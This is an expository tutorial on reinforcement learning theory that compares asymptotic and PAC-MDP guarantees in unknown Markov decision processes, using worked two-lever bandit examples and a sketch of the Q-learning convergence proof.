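# Asymptotic and PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning in Unknown Markov Decision Processes

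## What does a reinforcement learner know about its environment, and what must it find?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The learner takes an action in an environment, observes what happens, collects a numerical reward and acts again. Engineers use the method to train software that plays games, controls robots and steers vehicles, and more recently to fine-tune large language models. In most of these settings, nobody can specify in advance how the environment will respond to each action. The learner has to find out from samples, and because the responses are partly random, any finite number of samples can be misleading.

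Theorists have therefore asked what they can still guarantee about a learning algorithm. An asymptotic guarantee means that the learner's performance approaches the best possible in the limit. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that, with high probability, the learner settles for a poor solution no more than a certain number of times, and this bound can be computed before learning starts. Both guarantees assume the same model of the environment.

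### Markov decision processes

The environment is modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a), usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a delivery robot in an office building, the state is its position and whether it carries a parcel, and the actions are moves in four directions. The robot's wheels sometimes slip, so a move north succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it where it was. A completed delivery earns a reward of 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

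A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Its value from a state s is the total reward that it earns on average from there, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, keeps this sum finite. If rewards are at most 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1−γ). Theorists call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon because rewards much further away add little to the sum. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

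An optimal policy has the highest possible value, written V*. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) recall in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, some policy that uses neither memory nor randomness is optimal from every state. In practice, a slightly worse policy is often good enough. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of V*.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) consider not only discounted reward but also goals such as reaching a target or never entering an unsafe state. For goals like these, the value of a policy is the probability that a run of the system meets the goal. This value isn't discounted, so an accident in the distant future counts as much as one on the next step.

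For discounted rewards, most algorithms work with a second kind of value. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The optimal version, Q*, satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

The optimal value Q* of an action in a given state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. A learner that knows Q* can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q* value in each state.

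If the transition probabilities are known, value iteration can compute Q* without samples. It starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new guess and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the number of passes needed for accuracy ε is at most 1/(1−γ) times the logarithm of the ratio of the initial error to ε.

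### A running example with two levers

The smallest MDP in which there is anything to learn has one state and two actions, like a machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, the right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and either gives 0 otherwise. One-state problems like this are called multi-armed bandits, after the slot machine.

With γ = 0.9, always pulling the right lever has value 0.6/(1−0.9) = 6, and always pulling the left has value 5. The left-lever policy is therefore ε-optimal for ε = 1 but not for ε = 0.5. Tossing a fair coin between the levers at each step has value 5.5, which is just enough for ε = 0.5. The Bellman equation gives Q*(right) = 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 and Q*(left) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9. These differ by only 0.1 because Q*(left) is the value of pulling left once and right forever after. Pulling left at every step multiplies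 that loss by the effective horizon, which is 10 here.

### What "unknown" means

Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, distinguish reinforcement learning from classical decision theory by whether the model is known. Classical theory assumes a fully known model, whereas a reinforcement learner starts without one and so also faces a statistical estimation problem.

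In the setting of Alur and colleagues, the learner knows the set of states, the set of actions and the initial state, but not the transition probabilities. The delivery robot has a floor plan but doesn't know how often its wheels slip, or where. It also has no lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, so a given slip may happen once in ten moves or once in ten million.

Whether the learner knows the rewards matters less. Chen and colleagues assume that it knows the reward function, and remark that one can relax this assumption considerably. One can make the lever example fit the assumption, even though the learner there has to discover the payoffs, by having each pull lead to a state "paid" or a state "unpaid", with a known reward of 1 for entering "paid". The unknown 0.5 and 0.6 then become ordinary transition probabilities.

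Without P, the learner cannot evaluate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. A model-based learner estimates P by counting how often each transition occurs, then plans as if the estimate were correct. A model-free algorithm such as Q-learning estimates Q* directly from experience. The model-based approach needs much more memory. For a robot with 1,000 states and 4 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 4 million entries, while a table of action values has 4,000.

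### Three kinds of access to the environment

How much a learner can find out also depends on how it may collect samples. The most restrictive case is a single stream of experience. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that must follow "one unbroken chain of experience" from wherever it finds itself. If a robot falls down a stairwell and cannot climb out, it can then learn only about the bottom of the stairwell.

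A reset-and-step simulator removes that danger. In the formulation of Alur and colleagues, it keeps track of a current state and offers the learner two functions. Calling reset() puts the system back into its initial state. Calling step(a) samples a next state from the transition probabilities for action a, moves the system there and returns the new state. The learner never sees the probabilities themselves. The simulator may also be a physical robot, provided someone can put it back in its initial state.

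A reset only returns the learner to the initial state. Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* that a learner may have to play many episodes (runs from the initial state) before it reaches a particular state by chance. Suppose that a state lies behind ten successive choices between two actions, and that any wrong choice ends the attempt. A learner that chooses at random reaches that state once in 1,024 episodes on average.

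A generative model lets the learner sample from any state without first having to reach it. The learner names a state and an action, and receives a next state drawn from the corresponding transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues, who trace the idea to Kearns and Singh in 1999, value this abstraction because it separates how many samples an accurate decision requires from how to reach the states where those samples are collected.

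Real simulators often fall between these last two. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) explains that to query an arbitrary state, the learner would have to know which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images are valid frames of a video game. Returning to a visited state doesn't require this knowledge, and in most simulators it takes no more than saving a checkpoint. A simulator that lets the learner return only to states it has already visited is usually called a local simulator.

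The kinds of access can be ordered from strongest to weakest. A generative model can simulate reset-and-step access if the learner keeps track of the current state, and a reset-and-step simulator can provide an unbroken stream of experience if the learner never calls reset(). The reverse does not hold in general. So if a task provably requires many samples even with a generative model, it also requires many with the weaker kinds of access, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes. Sample counts may not be directly comparable, though, because a sample normally means one transition with a generative model but often means a whole episode with episodic access, and an episode may contain hundreds of transitions.

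### Output policies and executed policies

A learner usually has two policies at any moment: the executed policy, which it follows while gathering data, and the output policy, which it would report as its current best if stopped. Alur and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of a learning algorithm. In each iteration, the algorithm either resets the simulator or takes a step, and then outputs its current estimate of an optimal policy. A run therefore produces an infinite sequence of output policies π₁, π₂, π₃, …

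The executed policy and the output policy can differ a good deal, because a learner has to pull both levers to find out which is better. If it divides 1,000 pulls equally between them, the 500 pulls of the left lever yield on average 50 fewer units of reward in total than 500 pulls of the right lever would. The output policy may well be optimal by the end. Whether the lost reward matters depends on the application. In a simulator the loss is usually harmless, and Shah and colleagues accordingly describe their PAC problem as one of "pure exploration", in which only the policy that the algorithm finally returns counts. When a system learns while treating patients or steering a car in traffic, the harm comes from the policy it executes while learning.

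### Two ways to speak of certainty

Because samples are random, no learner can be guaranteed to succeed on every possible run. The right lever could fail a thousand times in a row. Guarantees therefore hold with a stated probability, and the two common phrases for this are easy to confuse.

An event happens with probability 1 if the exceptions have a total probability of zero. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin forever will see heads at some point with probability 1. An endless run of tails is logically possible, but the chance of n tails in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. This does not guarantee that the first head will appear within any fixed number of tosses.

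A statement that holds with probability at least 1−δ may fail with probability at most δ, which is fixed in advance. With δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty fails on average. The probability is over the random samples and any random choices the learner makes, not over environments. The transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, and a guarantee for a class of MDPs must hold for every MDP in the class, including the hardest.

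To get from samples to a statement of the latter sort, one needs a concentration bound, that is, a limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its true mean. The simplest is due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. For n independent observations between 0 and 1,

P( |sample average − true mean| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

If only errors in one direction matter, the factor of 2 in front disappears. If someone pulls the right lever 100 times, the bound on the chance that the average misses the truth by 0.1 or more is 2·exp(−2), or about 27%. By the same bound, 738 pulls are enough to bring the average within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence.

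### How many pulls tell the levers apart?

Suppose the learner pulls each lever n times and reports the one with the higher average. It can go wrong only if the left lever's average is at least 0.55 or the right lever's is at most 0.55. Each is an error of at least 0.05 in one direction and has probability at most exp(−2n × 0.05²). *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (2020) notes that giving each lever half of the gap is sensible when there are just two. To keep the total chance of failure below 5%, we can allow 2.5% for each lever. Solving for n again gives 738, so the learner needs 1,476 pulls in all.

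This figure is sufficient but larger than necessary. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two averages lowers it to 300 pulls of each lever, and the normal approximation gives about 135. That approximation requires knowing the spread of the payoffs, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires only that they lie between 0 and 1.

How fast the number of samples grows matters more than the constant. With the first method, shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the requirement from 738 pulls of each lever to almost 74,000, because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the gap. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number of pulls. Better algorithms cannot avoid this pattern. *A Hoeffding Inequality for Finite State Markov Chains* (2020) cites a 2004 result by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that any algorithm needs on the order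 of (K/ε²)·log(1/δ) samples in expectation to find, with probability at least 1−δ, one of K levers that is within ε of the best.

The calculation used the gap of 0.1, which the learner does not know, but the tolerance ε makes knowing it unnecessary. Suppose the learner accepts any lever whose average payoff per pull is within ε = 0.1 of the better lever's, and pulls each lever 738 times. If the true gap is 0.1 or less, either lever is good enough. If the gap is larger, the averages are even less likely to be in the wrong order, and the learner picks the better lever with at least 95% confidence. So 738 pulls per lever are enough for any pair of payout probabilities.

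## What exactly do the two guarantees promise?

We can calculate the 738 pulls per lever before the first pull, and a PAC guarantee provides such a number for a whole class of MDPs. An asymptotic guarantee provides no such number, but it covers every level of accuracy. Alur and colleagues define both guarantees as properties of the sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … that the learner outputs.

### The definitions

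Let V(π) and V* be the value of a policy π and the optimal value, both from the initial state. A learning algorithm converges in the limit for a class of goals if, in every MDP and for every goal in the class,

V(πₙ) → V* as n → ∞, with probability 1.

This means that for any ε > 0, there is an iteration after which all output policies are ε-optimal. That iteration can differ from run to run. Only the values have to converge, so if both levers are equally good, the learner may switch between them forever. The best-known algorithm with this guarantee is Q-learning, for which Watkins and Dayan published a convergence proof in 1992.

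For the PAC-MDP guarantee, call an output policy a mistake if it is not ε-optimal. An algorithm is PAC-MDP for a class of goals if there is a function h such that, for every ε and δ above 0, every MDP and every goal φ in the class,

P( total number of mistakes ≤ N ) ≥ 1−δ, where N = h(|S|, |A|, |φ|, 1/δ, 1/ε).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |φ| is the size of the goal's description. For discounted reward, the goal includes γ, and the known bounds grow with the effective horizon. h does not depend on the transition probabilities, so someone who knows only the size of the problem can work out N in advance.

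In this definition h may be any function, even one that grows exponentially with the number of states. Alur and colleagues call an algorithm efficient if h is a polynomial. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, require every PAC-MDP algorithm to make at most a polynomial number of mistakes, and reserve "efficient" for those that also need only polynomial computation per step. An algorithm with an exponential bound is therefore PAC-MDP only under the first definition. This looser definition makes negative results stronger. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that their results denying a PAC guarantee for some goals rule out every function h, however fast it grows.

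### Does the learner know ε and δ?

The formal definition does not specify whether the learner receives ε and δ before it starts, and this affects what the guarantee means. Suppose a single algorithm receives neither and satisfies the definition for all ε and δ. For any fixed ε, its probability of making infinitely many mistakes is at most δ for every δ, so it is zero. This holds for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so with probability 1 the learner makes only finitely many mistakes at every one of these levels, which is what convergence in the limit means. On this reading, every PAC-MDP algorithm would also have the asymptotic guarantee.

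The usual reading is weaker. Strehl and colleagues explicitly give the algorithm ε and δ as inputs, and the established algorithms need them. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, list six PAC methods that all depend on knowing ε in advance and eventually stop improving their policies. A PAC-MDP algorithm in the usual sense is really a family of learners, one for each choice of ε and δ. (Dann and colleagues' name for a guarantee that covers every ε in a single run is Uniform-PAC.)

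### One bound per environment, or one for all

An asymptotic guarantee gives some information about finite times. For a particular MDP and ε, the probability that all output policies from iteration T onward are ε-optimal never decreases as T grows. Since the learner converges with probability 1, this probability tends to 1, so for any δ > 0 it reaches at least 1−δ at some finite T.

A convergent learner thus also has a time after which, with high confidence, it makes no more mistakes. The two guarantees differ in the order in which the quantities appear:

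- Convergence in the limit: for every MDP, every ε and every δ, there is a time T such that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learner makes no mistakes from T onward.
- PAC-MDP: for every problem size, every ε and every δ, there is a number N such that, in every MDP of that size, the learner makes at most N mistakes with probability at least 1−δ.

In the first statement, T is chosen after the MDP and may depend on its unknown transition probabilities, whereas in the second, N is chosen before the MDP and must work for every MDP of a given size. If only finitely many transition functions were possible for each problem size, this difference would vanish, because the largest T would serve as N. But transition probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible MDPs, and there may be no largest T among them even though each T is finite.

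In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) consider the goal of reaching a target state. They prove that, with probability 1, there is a finite stage after which their algorithm outputs only optimal policies, which is more than convergence requires. But the stage depends on the smallest nonzero transition probability and on the gap in value between optimal and suboptimal policies. Both are properties of the unknown MDP, so a user cannot tell from the theorem whether the algorithm has passed that stage. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that the learner can compute when to stop if the required number of samples does not depend on the transition probabilities.

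### Neither guarantee implies the other

The two-lever machine is enough to show that the guarantees differ. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 2, so that a lever is good enough if its average payoff per pull is at most 0.2 below the other's. Suppose a learner pulls each lever 1,199 times. If the right lever's observed average is more than 0.15 higher than the left's, the learner chooses the right lever. Otherwise it chooses the left. It then reports that choice forever.

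This learner has a PAC guarantee for two-lever machines. It settles on a lever that is not good enough only if it misjudges the difference between the levers by at least 0.05. The chance of that is at most exp(−1,199 × 0.05²), or just under 5%, by Hoeffding's inequality applied to the difference between the two averages. So with 95% confidence the learner makes at most 2,398 mistakes, whatever the payout probabilities. For other values of ε and δ, it can set its threshold at three quarters of ε(1−γ) and pull each lever 16·ln(1/δ)/(ε(1−γ))² times, rounded up.

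On the original machine, the left lever pays out with probability 0.5 and the right lever with probability 0.6. The learner would choose the right lever only if it overestimated the difference by more than 0.05, so in at least 95% of runs it stays with the left lever forever. The value of that policy is 1 below the optimum, which is half of ε, so the learner satisfies its PAC guarantee even though it does not converge to the optimum.

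Dann and colleagues observe that an algorithm can satisfy a PAC bound while being ε/2 below the optimum in every episode, and that many algorithms do so because they stop learning once they find an ε-optimal policy.

To separate the guarantees in the other direction, we need a learner that converges but has no PAC bound. The delay before it behaves sensibly has to depend on the machine, because a fixed delay only adds a constant to the bound. For example, a learner that reports the left lever for its first trillion iterations and then behaves sensibly still has a PAC bound, which is larger by a trillion.

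A learner could pull the levers alternately and report the one with the higher average payout so far, with one exception. When the left lever pays out for the first time, in iteration t, the learner reports the left lever for the next t iterations, whatever the averages are. It then goes back to reporting the lever with the higher average.

This learner converges with probability 1 on every machine. The left lever either first pays out after finitely many iterations or never pays out, so the lapse always ends. After that, the law of large numbers ensures that the better lever, if there is one, eventually stays ahead.

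But suppose that the right lever pays with probability 0.6 and the left with a tiny probability q. For ε = 1, every report of the left lever is then a mistake. The first payout on the left takes 1/q pulls of that lever on average, or 2/q iterations, and the lapse that follows lasts just as long. It produces about 2,000 mistakes on average when q is one in a thousand, and about 2 million when q is one in a million. All these machines have the same size and the same goal, so a PAC guarantee would need the same N for all of them. But for any N, the learner will almost certainly make more than N mistakes if q is small enough.

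Nobody would build this learner, and for discounted reward its defect is easy to avoid. For some other goals, no algorithm can avoid it.

### Other meanings of "PAC" in reinforcement learning

The term PAC comes from the study of classification. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, a learner trains on labeled examples and then outputs a single rule. With probability at least 1−δ, this rule must misclassify new examples with probability at most ε. The learner is judged only on this rule, not on its performance during training.

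In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Fiechter (1994) carried this scheme over almost unchanged. The learner can use resets and must produce one policy that is ε-optimal from the initial state with probability at least 1−δ. Fiechter gave an algorithm that does this in polynomial time.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, then removed the need for a reset. To their knowledge, all earlier results for general MDPs in the standard setting were asymptotic and gave no bound on the number of actions or the computation time. Because their learner cannot return to the initial state, their guarantee for discounted reward is more modest. The learner halts in some state and outputs a policy that is near-optimal from that state.

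Most recent work uses "PAC" to mean that an algorithm stops and outputs one good policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) defines an (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm as one that, with probability at least 1−δ, outputs an ε-optimal policy after a specified number of episodes. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also requires a PAC algorithm to return one near-optimal policy, and treats the sequence of policies it executes along the way separately.

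Kakade counted something else. In the 2003 thesis, the learner never halts and has no separate test phase. It follows a single stream of experience, and the "sample complexity of exploration" is the number of time steps t at which

V^{A_t}(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε.

Here s_t is the learner's state at time t, and A_t is everything the algorithm will do from time t on, including further exploration and changes of policy. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same goal as marking some actions as exploration in hindsight, with a guarantee that the remaining actions follow an ε-optimal policy. Strehl and colleagues define an algorithm as PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1−δ, Kakade's count is below a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and the effective horizon.

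This differs from the count of Alur and colleagues in two ways. First, it concerns the behavior the learner executes, not the policy it outputs. Suppose a learner pulls the left lever one last time and the right lever ever after. Its behavior at that step has value 5.9, so for ε = 0.2 Kakade's count does not include the step. Alur and colleagues would count a mistake if the learner output "always pull left" at that step, because that policy has value 5. Conversely, a learner partway through a long phase of alternating between the levers has behavior worth about 5.5. Kakade counts those steps as mistakes, even if the learner already reports the right lever as its best guess.

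Second, Kakade measures the shortfall from the learner's current state. Kakade notes that the guarantee does not mean the learner finds a good policy from every state. The robot stuck at the bottom of the stairwell can earn nothing there, so every policy is optimal and it makes no further mistakes. The total count of mistakes can therefore be small even if an early mistake was disastrous. If the learner is reset to the same place after each episode, one can count bad episodes instead of bad steps, as Dann and colleagues do.

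### The number of mistakes and the date of the last one

Both versions of PAC-MDP limit how many mistakes a learner makes. Strehl and colleagues note that their definition doesn't restrict when the mistakes occur or how bad they are. They compare it to the mistake-bound model that Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, in which a learner makes a sequence of predictions and may get only a limited number of them wrong.

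Kakade's count leaves the timing of mistakes open for a good reason. Suppose the delivery robot can enter one wing of the building only when its wheels slip, which happens once in a million moves. Once there, it has to learn its way around, and it will make mistakes it could not have made earlier. If the slip is a thousand times rarer, these mistakes come about a thousand times later, but there need not be more of them. The learner has no lower bound on the slip probability, so it can't calculate a time by which it will have made its last mistake.

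Some descriptions of PAC-MDP blur this distinction. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) describes it as near-optimal behavior at all times after an exploration time τ, where τ is at most polynomial in the relevant quantities. Such a τ would also limit the number of mistakes, since they would all occur before τ. But a limit on the number of mistakes does not guarantee that such a τ exists, and in the building with the rarely visited wing, there is no τ that is independent of the slip probability.

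A PAC-MDP guarantee limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them, which is awkward for someone who wants a policy to deploy. If the guarantee allows 1,000 mistakes, the learner may make all of them by iteration 1,000, or it may make 999 by then and the last one at iteration 5,000,000. Someone who stops the learner at an iteration fixed in advance therefore has no guarantee about its latest policy.

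### From a bound on mistakes to a single policy

Choosing the iteration at random solves the problem. Let N be the bound on the number of mistakes, which holds with probability at least 1−δ, and let δ′ be a second failure probability. Run the learner for M = N/δ′ iterations, rounded up, and save every output policy. Then draw one of the M policies uniformly at random, independently of the run.

The drawn policy can fail to be ε-optimal in two ways. The learner may have made more than N mistakes, which has probability at most δ. Or it made at most N, and the draw hit one of them. Since at most N of the M policies are then mistakes, the probability of this is at most N/M, which is no more than δ′. Adding the two gives

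P( the drawn policy is not ε-optimal ) ≤ δ + δ′.

So the drawn policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1−δ−δ′. For the learner that favored the left lever, N was 2,398 and δ was 0.05. If δ′ is also 0.05, the learner has to run for 47,960 iterations, twenty times as long as in the original experiment, to guarantee an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 90%. The factor 1/δ′ is there because we generally don't know when the mistakes occur. In this case the extra iterations are unnecessary, because we know that this learner changes nothing after pull 2,398 and could simply use its final choice.

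High confidence from a single run requires many iterations. For δ′ = 0.001, the learner has to run for 1,000N iterations. Repeating shorter runs takes fewer. With δ = δ′ = 1/4, a run of 4N iterations yields an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that ten independent runs all fail is at most 1 in 1,024. One can then try out the ten candidate policies to estimate their values and keep the best. If every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the chosen policy is within 2ε of the optimum. The trials also require samples, but the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ′. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) obtains its PAC guarantee in this way. It draws one of the policies that the algorithm has used, repeats the experiment about 3·log(1/δ) times and keeps the best result. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially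 Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) shows in a short lemma that a random draw also turns a regret bound into a PAC guarantee.

The conversion in the opposite direction is simpler. Suppose that a learner halts after at most N iterations and outputs one policy, which is ε-optimal with probability at least 1−δ. If it reports arbitrary policies until it halts and its final policy forever after, then with probability at least 1−δ it makes at most N mistakes. For output policies, the guarantee of Alur and colleagues and the requirement to stop with one good policy are therefore interchangeable, apart from the loss from the random draw, and if either is impossible for some class of goals, so is the other.

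Kakade's count converts to a more limited guarantee. If we stop the learner at a random step among the first N/δ′, its behavior from then on is near-optimal with probability at least 1−δ−δ′, but only from the state in which it stopped. Kearns and Singh give the same form of guarantee. The behavior may include further learning, so the result is a copy of the algorithm with its memory, not necessarily a fixed table of actions.

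## Why does Q-learning reach the optimum with probability 1?

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action, and changes a single entry after each step. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then applies the update

Q(s, a) ← (1−α)·Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b) ].

The bracket, called the target, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state according to the current table. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the target. The formula contains no transition probabilities.

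### Five updates by hand

Suppose the delivery robot has two states, a corridor and a desk. In the corridor it can wait or move forward. Moving forward takes it to the desk with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. At the desk its only action is to deliver, which earns a reward of 1 and sends it back to the corridor. All other rewards are 0, and γ = 0.9. Someone who knows these numbers can solve the Bellman equation to get Q* values of about 5.03 for delivering, 4.48 for moving forward and 4.03 for waiting.

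The learner doesn't know them. It starts with a table of zeros and uses α = 0.5.

| Step | What happens | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves forward, reaches the desk | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Q(corridor, forward) = 0 |
| 2 | Delivers | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | Q(desk, deliver) = 0.5 |
| 3 | Moves forward, reaches the desk | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Q(corridor, forward) = 0.225 |
| 4 | Delivers | 1 + 0.9 × 0.225 = 1.2025 | Q(desk, deliver) = 0.851 |
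| 5 | Moves forward, slips | 0 + 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025 | Q(corridor, forward) = 0.214 |

The first delivery raises only the entry for the desk. The entry for the corridor rises one round later, when the robot next moves from there to the desk. In step 5 the estimate for moving forward falls, although moving forward is the right action. If the wheels had gripped, the target would have been 0.9 × 0.851, or about 0.766. The average of the two possible targets, weighted by their true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.710, which equals the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the current table.

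Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, therefore describe Q-learning as a stochastic form of value iteration. Value iteration averages over all possible next states, while Q-learning uses one sampled next state, which gives the right answer on average. This works because the maximum in the equation for Q* is inside the average. In the equation for V*, the maximum is outside the average, and the maximum of noisy samples is too high on average. If someone pulls each lever of the two-lever machine once, the larger payout is 0.8 on average, though the better lever pays only 0.6 on average.

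### The theorem

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry of the table converges to Q*(s, a) with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and γ is below 1.
- The table has a separate entry for every pair of state and action.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For every pair, the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃, … at its successive visits have an infinite sum, and their squares have a finite sum.

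The conditions on the step sizes go back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, whose 1951 paper founded stochastic approximation, the study of solving equations from noisy measurements. The standard example is αᵢ = 1/i, whose sum grows without limit while the sum of its squares converges to π²/6. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that the infinite-sum condition implies that the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often, since finitely many step sizes cannot have an infinite sum.

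Watkins and Dayan note that an update need not start in the state where the previous one ended, so the samples can come from a generative model, a reset-and-step simulator or a single stream of experience. These sources differ in how easily the learner can keep visiting every state-action pair. This is trivial with a generative model, but it can become impossible in a single stream if the learner enters a state it cannot leave.

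### What goes wrong without each condition

Watkins and Dayan concede that infinitely many visits to every pair may seem a strong requirement, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. An entry that the learner updates only ten times depends on ten samples, which may be unrepresentative. Consider a learner that pulls each lever once and then always pulls the one with the higher average payout. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the left lever pays on its first pull and the right one doesn't. The right lever's average is then 0 and the left lever's average stays above 0, so the learner never pulls the better lever again. Technion's *Efficient Exploration* describes the same problem for any bandit learner that always picks the action with the best average so far. Purely greedy learning can still work well in practice. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence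 Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, list a world-class backgammon program and systems for elevator control and space shuttle scheduling among its successes.

If the step sizes shrink too fast, their sum is finite and the initial guess never loses its influence. With αᵢ = 1/(i+1)², for example, the initial guess always keeps half of its weight. A learner that starts from 0 and estimates the average payout of the right lever would end up near 0.3 on average, although the true average is 0.6.

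If the step sizes shrink too slowly or not at all, the noise in the estimates never vanishes. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate for the right lever keeps fluctuating around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. This is larger than the difference between the two levers' values, so the learner's ranking of them would keep changing.

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, shows that the condition on rewards can be weakened to finite variance. Some condition is still necessary. If a lever's payouts follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, then the average of a million payouts is as widely scattered as a single payout, and Q* doesn't exist.

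With infinitely many states, each error might still shrink, but they may never all be small at the same time. If the learner replaces the table with a formula that has fewer parameters than there are state-action pairs, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may then fail to converge correctly.

Without discounting, a robot that delivers parcels forever earns an infinite total reward. Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to γ = 1 for tasks in which every policy eventually reaches a final state, and Tsitsiklis also covers some tasks in which bad policies can fail to reach one.

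### How the proof works

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the theorem holds because the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is a contraction, so the equation has only one solution, and because shrinking step sizes control the sampling noise. Jaakkola et al. and Tsitsiklis developed similar proofs at about the same time.

Write TQ for the table that results from putting Q into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The update then becomes

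Q(s, a) ← (1−α)·Q(s, a) + α·[ (TQ)(s, a) + w ],

where w is the difference between the sampled target and its average. In step 5 of the example, w was 0.2025 − 0.710, or about −0.51. Had the wheels gripped, it would have been about +0.06. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cancel.

The operator T is a contraction. Suppose every entry of Q is within D of its optimal value. Then for each next state s′, max_b Q(s′, b) is also within D of max_b Q*(s′, b). Averaging over next states can't increase this error, the rewards cancel, and the factor γ shrinks it. So every entry of TQ is within γD of its optimal value.

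For each state-action pair, W tracks the noise alone. It starts at 0 and changes by W ← (1−α)·W + α·w at every visit. With αᵢ = 1/i, W is the average of the noise terms so far, and it tends to 0 much as the average of many coin tosses tends to one half. For other step sizes, the finite sum of their squares limits the total variance the noise can add, and their infinite sum makes old noise fade.

This step requires the variance of w to stay bounded, and w depends on the table, so the table's entries must stay bounded too. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and all entries start between 0 and 1/(1−γ), then no target exceeds 1 + γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ), and the entries stay in that range. For rewards that are only assumed to have finite variance, Tsitsiklis needs a separate theorem to show that the entries stay bounded.

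Suppose that from some time on, every entry in the table is within D of its optimal value, so the table lies in a box around Q* that extends D in each direction. By the contraction, the average target lies within γD of Q*, so apart from noise, every update pulls its entry toward a smaller box. A visit with step size α multiplies the excess over γD by at most 1−α, and the product of these factors tends to 0 because the step sizes have an infinite sum. Once the accumulated noise is small enough, all entries therefore end up and stay within γ(1+2η)D of Q*, where η is a small margin for the noise. Tsitsiklis chooses η so that γ(1+2η) is below 1, which makes the new box smaller than the old one, and the argument repeats from the new box.

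With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.02, each box is 0.936 times as wide as the previous one. The errors start at 10 or less, so 70 boxes bring them below 0.1. The proof shows that the table enters each box after a finite time, but gives no bound on how long that takes.

Boxes suit Q-learning because the learner updates its entries at irregular times. An entry waiting for its next visit stays in the old box without disrupting the others. Earlier theorems in stochastic approximation measured the total error in other ways, such as Euclidean distance, but Tsitsiklis explains that the Bellman operator does not always shrink that distance. Jaakkola and colleagues also addressed this problem, with a general theorem for errors measured by their largest entry. Their proof splits the error into a part that contracts and a part that consists only of noise.

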